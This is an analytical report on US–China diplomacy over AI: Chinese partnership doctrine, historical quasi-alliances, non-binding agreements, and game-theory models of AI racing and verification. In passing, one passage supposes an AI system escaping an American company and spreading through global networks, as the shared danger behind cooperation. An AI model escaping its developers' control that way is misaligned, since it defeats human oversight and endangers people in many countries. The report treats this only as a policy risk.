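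China therefore regularly uses only one part of the Russian formula for the United States. On arriving at the White House in September 2026, Xi said that the two countries "must hold the line of no conflict and no confrontation between us" (News India Times, *China and US must hold line of no conflict, no confrontation*, 2026). The two countries hardly need to state that they are not allies. The absence of the third-party clause is more notable, because several governments worry about what Washington and Beijing might agree on without them.

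### Two readings of "strategic stability"

The current label, from 2026, is a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Nuclear strategists use "strategic stability" for a situation in which neither side gains by striking first, but the label covers much more. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* describes it as a Chinese attempt to frame the whole relationship, as much about politics and economics as about the military balance.

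A White House fact sheet in May devoted one sentence to the phrase, basing the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". Most of the fact sheet was about trade, including two new boards, 200 Boeing aircraft, and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases. It did not mention Taiwan or AI.

Wang explained the phrase in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), and said that it would guide relations for "the next three years and beyond", roughly the rest of Trump's term. He said stability should be "positive", with cooperation as the mainstay; "healthy", with competition kept within proper limits; "constant", so that the relationship does not swing sharply; and "lasting", meaning no war. Lasting stability, he said, required both sides to respect each other's core interests and abide by the three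 joint communiqués of 1972, 1978 and 1982, which deal largely with Taiwan.

Comparing the two accounts, Liu writes that Washington advertised deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine. She notes that in Washington "strategic stability" often implies reducing risk between rivals, whereas Beijing also wants the United States to stop defining the relationship mainly as competition.

By September the American wording had moved closer to China's. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in August that the US ambassador, David Perdue, had spoken of "respect and reciprocity". After the Washington summit both governments used "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) gives the American version. The White House still headed its fact sheet "a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship", leaving out "respect".

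Wang then defined all three terms for reporters, according to the Xinhua report *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-US relationship* (2026). He named no American policies in his definitions, so the last column below is an inference.

| Term | Wang's definition | What Beijing could cite it against |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | Respect for sovereignty and territorial integrity, for each country's social system, and for "core interests and major concerns" | Arms sales to Taiwan |
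| Fairness | Mutual benefit and consultation, no zero-sum game, and no seeking of "unilateral absolute advantage" | Export controls that protect an American lead in AI |
| Reciprocity | Equal sovereignty, no bullying, and equal attention to each side's concerns | Sanctions on Chinese companies |

Wang's definition of fairness matters most for AI. American officials openly want to stay ahead of China, and they would have trouble defending that position if they accepted his definition. But Washington agreed only to the word, which Wang defined afterwards in a press briefing.

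Americans disagree about whether the phrase is worth having. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, presents it as a way for Beijing to gain time and head off new tariffs and export controls. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Xi Comes to Washington* warns Trump not to trade strategic advantages for "tactical stability". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* is more hopeful, calling both sides' agreement to the phrase "notable and promising" but cautioning against an overreaction.

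An incident channel fits either reading, since both include avoiding disaster. The readings would differ in a dispute over something else, such as Taiwan. If stability only means lower risk, that dispute is a reason to keep the AI talks going. In Wang's version, Taiwan affects "the entire relationship", so Beijing could treat an American arms sale to Taiwan as grounds for stopping the talks.

### What China says about AI itself

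China's most direct statement is the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. In it, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". The ministry also rejects barriers and disruption of the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which is how Beijing usually describes American chip controls. The United Nations has circulated the text as an official document.

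Similar language had appeared before. ChinaTalk's *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance* cites a 2022 Chinese paper that denounced "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development". In July 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that "a certain developed country" was building "exclusive small clubs" in pursuit of technological dominance.

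China followed the Initiative with a Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan is more cooperative in tone: its principles include respect for sovereignty and open cooperation, and much of it concerns infrastructure, data, technical standards and help for developing countries. Premier Li Qiang was more pointed in his speech at the conference, warning that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies.

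The AI texts share vocabulary with the general doctrine. In 2017 Wang wanted partnerships to create "common instead of exclusive circles of friends", and in the AI texts China complains of exclusive groups and clubs. But China uses the third-party principle to describe its own relationships, while in the AI texts it mostly tells other countries how to behave.

The wording of the 2023 Initiative would also limit what China could agree to with the United States. An agreement to warn each other about a runaway system would be compatible with it, because such warnings would not obstruct anyone. But a joint effort to keep the strongest models or chips away from other countries would be the kind of exclusive group that the Initiative condemns. Keeping them from terrorists, which Bessent has given as an aim, is easier to reconcile with the text, because the wording refers to obstructing countries.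 The Initiative also calls for AI technology to be available on open-source terms, so Beijing would have to qualify its position before it could promise to hold back a dangerous open-weight model.

Chinese officials can also see a safety proposal as obstruction, especially when it comes from a company ahead of its Chinese competitors. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to "pace" frontier AI development. A Chinese government spokesperson dismissed the proposal as unfair and as an attempt to hold back Chinese competition, according to WBJB's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026).

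### Is the formula in any US–China text on AI?

In September, neither the AI item in the list of summit results carried by Xinhua nor the matching American passage mentioned third parties. At a briefing on 7 September, Mao Ning used third-party language about Venezuela, but when a reporter asked about the coming AI talks, she replied only that the two countries "maintain communication on AI".

At the White House, Xi told Trump that the two countries compete in AI but "have even more reasons to cooperate", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). He said they should use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other" and work together to prevent misuse. These remarks concern how the two countries treat each other and include no promise to anyone else.

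Official Chinese texts support the claim that Beijing wants AI cooperation with Washington and opposes exclusive groups that hold others back. China has not promised that this cooperation would follow the third-party principle. That is an inference from what it says about partnerships in general, though a reasonable one, since Beijing is unlikely to announce that it has joined the United States against a third party.

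The omission may mean very little. The Chinese item is very short, and China normally uses the formula for partnerships, while its relationship with the United States is not officially one. American drafters might also have refused a phrase that Beijing uses to criticise US alliances.

Outside AI, the two governments were willing to discuss third countries. In September they agreed that Iran should not develop nuclear weapons. They also recalled that they had been "allies in World War II", and Wang told reporters that both had a duty to prevent "the resurgence of militarism". He linked this to the anniversary of the Tokyo Trials, at which Allied judges tried Japan's wartime leaders, so he evidently had Japan in mind. Japan is an American ally, and its government might welcome a sentence in the next AI text saying that the arrangement isn't aimed at any third country.

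## Do ties short of alliance avoid targeting others in practice?

Most of China's partnerships probably target no other country, but its closest security ties have usually been with countries that shared an opponent with it. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States and China worked together against the Soviet Union without a treaty. China and Russia both want to limit American power, and China and Pakistan both have border disputes with India. In all three cases, Beijing has said at some point that the relationship was not aimed at another country.

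A US–China arrangement on AI would be unusual, because the danger that brings the two governments together would not be a state.

### Names for ties without a defence treaty

In *‘Alignment’, not ‘alliance’*, Wilkins (2011) complained that people say "alliance" without thinking, and named three other forms of alignment: coalitions, security communities and strategic partnerships. States form a coalition for one war or mission and then disband it. Members of a security community, such as the Nordic countries, no longer expect to fight one another. In a separate article, Wilkins sorted Asia's security ties into American alliances, the partnerships around the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (a regional body that includes China and Russia), and the security community of Southeast Asian states.

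Two more terms describe ties close to alliance. An entente is an understanding that two states will support each other, without a firm promise to fight. Korolev (2024), in *The stadial model of alignment formation (SMAF)*, gives the example of Britain and France before the First World War, whose entente created stronger expectations of help than many formal alliances did. A quasi-alliance rests on informal security arrangements. Sun (2009) applied the term to Syria and Iran, which cooperated on security without a military pact.

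In *China's Quasi-alliance Diplomacy in the New Era*, Sun (2012) suggested that China could adopt quasi-alliances as a third way between alliance and partnership. He listed four conditions for a quasi-alliance, including rival political blocs and an "overwhelming security threat".

Decoding China's dictionary entry *Partnership* concludes that China uses its partnerships to counter what it sees as American hegemony. Beijing's own view of partnerships is close to that of *International Alignment between Interests and Ideology* (Strüver 2016), which calls alliances "threat-driven" and partnerships "goal-driven", meaning that partners come together to trade or solve problems.

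### What to look for

Since governments choose these labels themselves, military conduct is better evidence. Korolev ranks military cooperation in seven steps. Confidence-building measures come first, then regular consultations, then transfers of military technology and exchanges of personnel, and then regular joint exercises. The last three make up advanced alignment, in which two armed forces begin to work as one. He puts little weight on treaties. The United States and Israel cooperate far more closely without a defence treaty than China and North Korea do with one.

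The AI incident channel would be the weakest kind of tie. It hardly counts as diplomatic alignment, since enemies form such ties too. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, opened their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis.

A high ranking on the scale doesn't prove that a tie is aimed at another country, either. Two navies can practise rescuing sailors together without threatening anyone. Better clues are where partners train, whom they practise fighting and whose missiles they track.

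| Sign | US–China, 1971–89 | China–Russia | China–Pakistan | China–North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to fight for each other | No | No | No | Yes, since 1961 |
| Consultation | Frequent visits, no duty | Duty under the 2001 treaty | Regular talks | Duty under the 1961 treaty |
| Joint exercises | Hardly any | Frequent, some far from both countries | Regular | None of any size in public |
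| Arms and technology | Limited American sales in the 1980s | Russian weapons and help with missile warning | Most of Pakistan's imported weapons | UN embargo |
| Intelligence | Joint tracking of Soviet missile tests | Little is public | India alleges live battlefield data | Little is public |
| Likely opponent | Soviet Union | United States | India | United States and South Korea |

### The United States and China against the Soviet Union

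After border fighting with Soviet troops in 1969, Mao's government began to see Moscow as a greater danger than Washington. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, flew secretly to Beijing in July 1971. *China's emerging partnership network* (Li and Ye, 2019) calls the relationship from 1972 to 1982 a quasi-alliance.

The Shanghai Communiqué, which the two governments issued during Nixon's visit in February 1972, contains an early version of the third-party principle. It says neither side would enter into agreements or understandings with the other "directed at other states". The same passage says both opposed efforts by any other country to establish "hegemony" in the Asia-Pacific region. Beijing then used that word mainly for the Soviet Union, so the two governments were targeting a third party while denying it.

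Later cooperation between the United States and China more clearly targeted the Soviet Union. After the 1979 revolution in Iran, the United States lost the listening posts it had used there to follow Soviet missile tests. American and Chinese intelligence then set up replacements in Xinjiang, in China's far west. The CIA also bought Chinese weapons for Afghans fighting Soviet troops.

Li and Ye date the end of the quasi-alliance to 1982 because China then turned to non-alignment and declared its independence from both superpowers. But most of the American arms sales to China came afterwards. In the mid-1980s the United States agreed to sell it torpedoes, artillery-locating radars, and new electronics for its fighter jets.

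Washington suspended the sales in June 1989, after the killings around Tiananmen Square. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had visited Beijing the month before to repair relations, so the United States and China had also lost much of their reason for overlooking their differences.

A Chinese official could reasonably justify the policy as self-defence, because the Soviet Union had a large army on China's northern border. But that doesn't show that the policy had no target, since members of formal alliances usually say they are defending themselves too.

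### China and Russia

China and Russia have been more consistent in denying that they target anyone. Their 2001 treaty, which requires them to consult if threatened but does not require them to fight, already contained that denial. But their military exercises suggest that they do target others. Papageorgiou and Feklyunina (2025), in *Alignment as a process*, report 35 joint exercises between 2011 and 2021. Russia once used its large Vostok exercises to rehearse defending itself against China, but in 2018 Chinese troops took part and the exercise simulated a conflict with NATO.

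The locations of Chinese and Russian naval exercises also suggest that the partnership is aimed at others. The two navies held their first joint exercise in the Mediterranean in May 2015. The following year they trained in the South China Sea, after an international tribunal had ruled against China's claims there. The Diplomat's *Beyond the Putin-Xi Relationship* (2023) describes the concern that such exercises could let them act in two regions at once and stretch American forces. In 2019 President Vladimir Putin also said that Russia was helping China build a missile-attack warning system. Such a system is defensive, but it is presumably meant to detect American missiles.

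A few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Putin and Xi declared a friendship with "no limits" and repeated that it was neither an alliance nor directed against any third party. After the invasion, Chinese officials largely accepted Russia's explanation of the war and blamed the United States. Trade between China and Russia rose from $146 billion in 2021 to more than $190 billion in 2022 and over $200 billion in 2023.

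China also limited its support for Russia. It abstained when the United Nations voted on the invasion of Ukraine, and it did not openly supply weapons. Beijing says it respects the sovereignty and territorial integrity of all countries, trades normally with Russia and wants a negotiated peace.

Critics reject this account. Papageorgiou and Feklyunina note that American intelligence described China as "an increasingly important buttress" for Russia's war effort. MERICS's *Why China Isn’t Backing Away From Alignment With Russia* accuses Beijing of ignoring Russia's breach of the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. China had also had a strategic partnership with Ukraine since 2011, so the third-party principle should have protected Ukraine both as a country outside the Chinese–Russian partnership and as China's own partner.

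Both accounts are partly true. China stayed out of the war, which an ally might have joined, and selling machinery to customers on both sides is different from sending troops. But Chinese trade helped Russia keep fighting, and Beijing accepted that result. Its conduct fits "non-alliance" much better than "not targeting any third party".

Scholars also disagree about how close China and Russia have become. *Assessing the China-Russia Quasi-Alliance* (Goldstein 2026) calls the relationship a quasi-alliance and says that American foreign policy has been its main driver. *Towards a Global Partnership Network* (Yue 2018) similarly traces the partnership to a shared discomfort with American dominance and a willingness to confront it together. Papageorgiou and Feklyunina more cautiously call it a "thick strategic partnership", because China has wanted to preserve its economic links with the United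 States and has not seen the American threat quite as Russia does. Russia accounts for only about 3 per cent of China's trade. The two countries have also stayed neutral or noncommittal on many of each other's main disputes, including Crimea and Taiwan.

### Pakistan and North Korea

Pakistan may be the closest thing China has to an ally in practice. A 2015 Carnegie Endowment commentary called it China's only full-fledged ally by the standard of military cooperation. Li and Ye compared the official announcements of six partnerships across seven areas, including military exchange, space and respect for each other's "core interests". Only the partnerships with Russia and Pakistan covered all seven, while the one with Belgium covered just the economy and culture.

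India is the obvious reason for China's military ties with Pakistan. China fought a border war with India in 1962, and Pakistan has fought several wars with India. China supplies most of Pakistan's imported weapons, and the two countries developed a fighter jet together. In May 2025, during four days of fighting with India, Pakistan's air force used Chinese jets and missiles. An Indian general, Rahul Singh, later said that China had also given Pakistan live information about Indian positions. China's foreign ministry replied that its defence cooperation with Pakistan was normal and did not target any third party.

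General Singh published no evidence that China gave Pakistan live information, and Pakistan denied that it had received outside help. But nobody disputes that China supplied Pakistan with weapons. China may not want a war between India and Pakistan, but it knows that Pakistan is likely to use those weapons against India.

China has been North Korea's treaty ally since 1961, but its armed forces do much more with Pakistan's from day to day. Beijing repeatedly voted between 2006 and 2017 for UN sanctions on North Korea over its nuclear and missile tests. Those sanctions ban arms sales, and the Chinese and North Korean armies do not hold large joint exercises in public.

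China's defense treaty with North Korea still matters, because American planners have to consider that China might enter a war in Korea, as it did in 1950. Pakistan has no Chinese promise to defend it.

### Which countries become partners?

Russia and Pakistan are exceptional, so their cases are weak evidence about the other countries in China's network. Two statistical studies have looked for a pattern across the whole network.

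Strüver listed the 67 countries that had formed a partnership with China by the end of 2014 and studied what made a country more likely to form its first one in a given year. His data covered the world's other sovereign states from 1990 to 2014. He dropped the years after a country's first partnership and some cases with missing figures, which left 3,062 country-years. He used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the chance of a yes-or-no outcome.

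The strongest factor was a country's military weight in its own region, which Strüver measured mainly by military spending. Moving from the lowest value to the highest raised the average chance of a partnership with China from 1.2 to 32.4 per cent. For oil and metal production, the chance rose from 1.7 to 10.9 per cent. Ideology mattered much less. Democracies and countries whose UN votes resembled China's were more likely to become partners, but each factor added at most about three percentage points. A socialist legal tradition had no clear effect.

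Strüver concludes that China chooses partners for their economic and diplomatic value, which supports Beijing's account, but less firmly than it seems to. None of his variables directly measures a shared military threat, so the study cannot rule one out as a motive. It also counts every first partnership equally, whether the partner is Russia or a small trading nation.

Li and Ye emphasize the United States more. By their count, China had partnerships with 78 countries at the end of 2016, or 45 per cent of those with which it had diplomatic relations. Using data from 1991 to 2014, they modelled separately which countries were partners at all and which of three grades, from regular to comprehensive strategic, each partner held.

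In the first model, sharing a border with China made the odds of a partnership about ten times higher. Larger economies and countries that attracted more foreign investment were also more likely to be partners. Fuel exporters were not. This seems to contradict Strüver, although he measured each country's share of world production, while Li and Ye measured fuel as a share of each country's exports.

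Li and Ye also found that partnerships became more likely as the power gap between the United States and China widened. They read this as evidence that China uses partners to relieve American pressure. In the second model, however, China favoured the highest grade of partnership as the gap narrowed.

The study's finding about American pressure is its weakest part. In any given year, the gap between the United States and China is the same for every third country, so it might help explain when China sought partners but cannot explain why China chose Thailand over another country. Many other things also changed between 1991 and 2014, including China's wealth and its leaders.

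Neither study measures how partners treat other countries. Still, a network that includes Belgium, Jamaica and Ireland is unlikely to be a covert military bloc. The third-party principle is probably accurate for most of China's partners and least accurate for the few with the deepest military ties to China, which are the partners that worry other governments.

Two states can cooperate closely without a treaty, and in these cases they often did so because they shared an opponent. Three cases can't establish a rule, particularly as all three stand out for their military content.

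### Can a danger that is not a state supply the motive?

An arrangement between the United States and China to prevent loss of control over AI would address a shared danger rather than another country. It could therefore follow the principle of not targeting third parties more faithfully than the Shanghai Communiqué did, although it might still affect other countries.

Governments can work together against a shared danger without becoming close in other ways. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the campaign that eradicated smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared complete in 1980. Governments have also cooperated against terrorism. Strüver notes that Washington used strategic partnerships under President George W. Bush to win support for its fight against terrorism. Of the six partnerships that Li and Ye compared, four included work on counter-terrorism or security.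 One of the four was China's partnership with Romania, and that agreement did not mention military exchange.

The danger of losing control of AI could be a steadier motive for cooperation than a common enemy. In the 1970s, Chinese leaders worried that Washington would improve relations with Moscow at China's expense. Neither the United States nor China could make a separate deal with an AI system that nobody controls. If a system escaped from an American company and spread through the world's computer networks, China would suffer too, so each side has a selfish reason to want the other's safeguards to work.

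One objection is that the two governments may see the danger differently. Papageorgiou and Feklyunina argue that states need to agree on where a threat comes from, how severe it is and how urgent it is before they can form a coalition or an alliance. In 1971 Chinese leaders could count the Soviet divisions on their border, but a catastrophic loss of control over AI has not happened, and experts disagree about how likely it is. Xi's and Trump's public remarks also suggest different levels of worry. But Papageorgiou and Feklyunina also find that strategic partnerships can last without a shared view of threats, so their argument is a much weaker reason to doubt that the two countries can run a channel for warnings than to doubt that AI will make them close.

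A more serious difficulty is that the danger comes from the two countries' own companies. The United States and China did not have to weaken themselves to resist the Soviet Union, but reducing the risk from AI could mean releasing a model later or telling a rival how a safeguard failed. Each government may suspect that the other recommends caution in order to catch up or stay ahead.

Smallpox is a less encouraging case. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, Moscow was turning the virus into a weapon while it was helping to eradicate the disease. AI makes such double conduct easier, because a model that finds flaws in software can help to repair a network or break into it.

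The United States and China could also disagree about what the danger is, as they have over terrorism. In 2002 Washington put the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group that Beijing blamed for attacks, on a terrorism list. In 2020 it took the group off another such list, saying there had been no credible evidence for over a decade that the group still existed. Beijing objected angrily. With AI, the disagreement could start during an incident. If a system running on American servers broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have to decide whether it was an accident or an American attack.

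A danger like this can probably support narrow cooperation, such as warnings and some exchange of safety methods, but it is unlikely to produce the closeness of the early 1980s, when American and Chinese intelligence officers shared listening posts. A serious accident could change that. In early 1969, few people in either capital expected Nixon to visit Beijing, but he went three years after Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border.

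## Why would a state keep a promise that does not bind it?

A state usually keeps a non-binding promise because it would lose more than it would gain by breaking it. States keep treaties for much the same reason, since no world police force makes governments honour them. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, write that compliance with either kind often depends on self-interest, reciprocity, reputation and informal sanctions.

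Whether a state would keep a non-binding promise about AI therefore depends on what it promised. A government has little to gain by staying silent about an AI system that has escaped and is spreading abroad, but it might gain a great deal by promising to slow the training of new models and then secretly continuing as before.

### Why leave the law out?

Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argues that governments choose informal deals to avoid a visible national pledge, skip ratification, move quickly and quietly, and keep the option of changing or abandoning the deal. His abstract cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which the United States and the Soviet Union settled informally. Part of that settlement, the removal of American missiles from Turkey, stayed secret for years, whereas a treaty would have put the trade before the Senate.

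Easy revision matters more for AI than it did for missiles. A rule based on the size of a training run could be out of date within a year if developers find a way to get the same ability with less computing power.

Legal force is only one of the choices that drafters make. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal 2000) defines "hard" law as precise and binding obligations that a third party, such as a court, can interpret. "Soft" law relaxes at least one of those features, so a treaty full of vague duties can be soft too. Conversely, an AI agreement could disclaim all legal force and still state exactly who must call whom within how many hours. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala similarly treats an agreement's legal form, its substance and its arrangements for review as separate choices. Legal force does not supply information about how states are performing, and *Information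 and International Agreements* (Raustiala 2010) describes a lack of such information as often a major barrier to cooperation.

American officials have come to rely on non-binding texts. Bradley and colleagues collected more than 800 joint statements and more than 2,400 formal documents such as memoranda, partly by suing three government departments. Over half of the formal documents provide for exchanging information. By 2016, when their comparison ends, non-binding agreements were beginning to outnumber binding executive agreements. The collection has gaps, and it may exaggerate the growth because older records are harder to find. But nearly all the officials they interviewed also reported using such agreements more. The figures don't show how many of these promises governments kept.

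The main drawbacks of a non-binding promise are that it signals less commitment and is easy to abandon. A public debate in a legislature shows the other side how much support a promise has at home, while a promise made only by an official may lapse when that official leaves. One American nuclear regulator told Bradley and colleagues that her office generally prefers binding agreements even for sharing information, because they add emphasis to the commitment. An antitrust official at the Justice Department described non-binding texts as "trust-building exercises" and said his division tended to use them with China, India and Russia. On that view, a non-binding promise starts a relationship that may later lead to a binding one.

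Promises between states are hard to enforce, so the legal scholar Guzman finds it puzzling that governments so often leave out features that would make their promises more credible. Guzman and Meyer suggest that states may be trying to limit their losses. Heavier sanctions deter more breaches, but a sanction between states usually leaves the two sides worse off in total. If Washington and Beijing expect some accidental breaches, such as an alert that arrives late because nobody was sure what had happened, both may prefer a light penalty.

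### Two states, one choice

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide once whether to develop AI carefully or to rush, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are invented. A higher number means a better result for that state, counting safety, wealth and power together.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A rushes | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

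Both states do best if both are careful. But if one is careful and the other rushes, the careful state gets nothing, because it falls behind and still has to live with the other's dangerous system.

A's decision depends on how far it trusts B. If the probability that B will be careful is *p*, A gets an average of 4*p* by being careful and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, by rushing. Being careful is the better choice only if 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, which means *p* must be above 2/3.

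If A puts the chance at 60 per cent, care is worth 2.4 and rushing 2.6, so A rushes. At 70 per cent, care is worth 2.8 and rushing 2.7, so A takes care. Two states that both want the careful outcome can still rush because each is slightly too suspicious of the other. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

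If a promise raises each side's trust in the other from 60 to 70 per cent, both will want to keep it, even though no court enforces it. But the promise doesn't prove good intentions. A state that plans to rush gets 3 if its rival is careful and only 2 if its rival also rushes, so it would make the same promise. A promise is more persuasive when the state also gives something up, for example by letting the other side's experts watch a test.

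### When cheating pays

The game changes if the lone rusher's payoff rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the winner of the race would gain a large military advantage. If B is careful, A gets 5 by rushing and 4 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 0 by being careful. A therefore does better by rushing even if it fully trusts B to be careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round a promise to be careful gives neither state a reason to keep it. Both states rush and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had been careful.

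The result can change if the two states face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each side is careful until the other cheats, then rushes in every later round. Let *w* be the weight a state puts on the next round, so that if *w* is 0.9, a point next round is worth 0.9 points now. The weight falls if leaders are impatient or doubt that there will be a next round.

A state that stays careful earns 4 in every round, for a total of 4/(1 − *w*). A state that cheats earns 5 once and 2 in every later round, for a total of 5 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Multiplying both totals by (1 − *w*) gives 4 for care and 5 − 3*w* for cheating, so staying careful is at least as good as cheating if *w* is at least 1/3. This threshold is low because cheating gains one point now but loses two in every later round.

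Secrecy raises the minimum *w* needed to sustain care. If the cheating stays hidden for one more round, the cheat earns 5 twice before the retaliation starts, and care holds only if the square of *w* is at least 1/3, which means *w* must be at least about 0.58. If the cheat has five rounds before the other side reacts, *w* must be at least about 0.80, and with ten rounds it must be at least about 0.90.

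Detection doesn't have to be certain, though. Suppose inspectors have the same chance, *q*, of catching a cheat in each round. The lowest weight that sustains care is then 1/(1 + 2*q*), which is 0.5 when the chance is 50 per cent and about 0.67 when it is 25 per cent. A mediocre inspection every round is worth having, provided it does not accuse the innocent.

These figures are illustrations and nobody should read them as estimates for the United States and China. The game also leaves out a good deal:

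- The real choice is a matter of degree, and dozens of companies make it along with the two governments.
- The two sides are not equal, and each has to guess how the other values the outcomes.
- Permanent retaliation is too harsh for a world with false alarms, since one misread satellite image would end cooperation for good.
- One side may believe it can win outright in this round, and then the threat of retaliation in later rounds means little.

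Repetition doesn't guarantee care either. If both sides expect rushing for ever, neither gains by being careful alone, so a bad start can last.

### Which game are Washington and Beijing playing?

Several recent papers try to answer this, and they disagree mainly because they put different numbers on the danger.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Supporters of a race believe that the first country to build such a system would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, Katzke and Futerman reply, that country's rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, and losing control of a system that strong could destroy the country that built it. A race would then be worse for both sides than restraint.

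In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table seems to swap these last two numbers, but the text makes the meaning clear.) With those payoffs, a state does better by holding back if the chance that its rival will also hold back is just over 11 per cent or higher, compared with 67 per cent in the first game above. The larger the gap in value between mutual restraint and a mutual race, the less a state needs to trust its rival.

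*Against racing to AGI* (2025) ends with the same ranking of outcomes, after raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 on the ground that cooperation limits the risks. Both papers make a reasonable case, but a critic who thinks the danger is smaller can change a few numbers and turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

The payoffs can be even worse for cooperation. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two safe players get 1 each per round and two unsafe players get 2 each, so without a disaster both are better off ignoring safety. Game theorists call this Deadlock, and a promise of restraint has no purpose here because neither side wants restraint. Once the maximum risk of disaster passes about 13 per cent, mutual safety gives the higher total payoff, although being unsafe remains tempting in each round. The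 experiment's main finding is that falling behind drives unsafe choices, which is a reason to worry about the country that is behind, currently China.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, look at that imbalance more closely. In their model two states either race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause. The result depends on how costly each state thinks a loss of control would be, how far apart the two are, how much the winner gains, and how certain they are that superintelligence can be built at all. Four situations come out of this:

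- In "safe harmony", both fear catastrophe enough to pause without being asked.
- In "trust", both prefer a joint pause but each fears that the other will race.
- In "subversion", the leader pauses and the state behind it races to catch up.
- In "preemption", both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level.

If the American and Chinese systems are almost equal, as some benchmarks suggest, the model points towards preemption unless both governments take the danger very seriously. With a lead of seven to nine months, subversion becomes a bigger worry, and American opponents of a pause usually describe this risk. The paper argues that fear of losing control is rising, but much of its evidence consists of open letters and opinion polls. It has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing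 superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) treat time more fully in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They model two firms, though they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only "pacing", in which the leader stops to let safety knowledge catch up, is stable when the danger is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either can be stable, as in the trust dilemma.

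Pacing slows profit growth. In the model, two equal firms do better by pacing together than by racing together if the yearly risk of disaster from racing is at least as large as the growth they give up. Suppose that racing would make each firm's profits grow by 20 per cent a year and that safety advances at half of full speed. Pacing would lower that growth by about 10 percentage points, so the firms would do better by pacing if racing brought a risk of disaster of at least roughly 10 per cent a year.

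In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing arrangement, a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, while the leader may stand still. Washington wants to keep its lead, so it would probably reject such an arrangement. They also find that pacing is harder to sustain when capabilities stay hidden for a time, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. AI companies routinely have internal models that the public has not seen.

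Which game the two governments think they are in depends on what Xi and Trump believe, and none of these papers measures that. Trump's description of AI as "almost completely good" seems to fit Deadlock better than a trust dilemma.

### Would a treaty solve the problem?

The obvious objection to a non-binding promise is that a state can abandon it. Breaking a treaty has more serious consequences. Hathaway notes in *Nonbinding International Agreements* that it may damage a state's reputation and bring reciprocal penalties, even where nobody expects legal enforcement.

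In the second game, suppose that a state that breaks a treaty while its partner keeps it loses two points in reputation. Its payoff falls from 5 to 3, which turns the prisoner's dilemma back into the trust dilemma. But it loses those points only if someone finds out. If the chance of that is one in two, the expected loss is one point, and cheating on a careful partner is worth 4, the same as keeping the promise. If the chance is lower, cheating is worth more than keeping the promise, even though the treaty makes it illegal.

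The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme in violation of a binding treaty, the 1972 convention that banned such weapons but had no inspections. Governments also do not always include penalties in their treaties. *What's left out and why?* examines whether states rely on informal punishment when an agreement lacks the enforcement provisions that a statistical model predicts for it.

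The United States never ratified the nuclear treaty SALT II, but in 1981 the State Department said that it would not undercut the treaty if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. Reagan, who disliked the treaty, repeated that policy in 1985. In 1984 he had accused Moscow of breaching both "legal obligations and political commitments", which Moscow denied. His complaints were about specific missiles that American monitoring had detected, and the United States could detect a breach about as easily whether the promise was legal or political.

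The harder problem is verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same. A calculation based on *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) shows how much the speed of detection matters. It assumes that keeping an agreement is worth 1, winning a race is worth 2 and losing is worth nothing, and that a race has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the other side detects cheating quickly, the first to cheat has about an even chance of winning, so cheating is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 2, or 0.8, which is less than keeping the agreement. If cheating stays hidden long enough to raise that chance to 90 per cent, it is worth 1.44, which is more.

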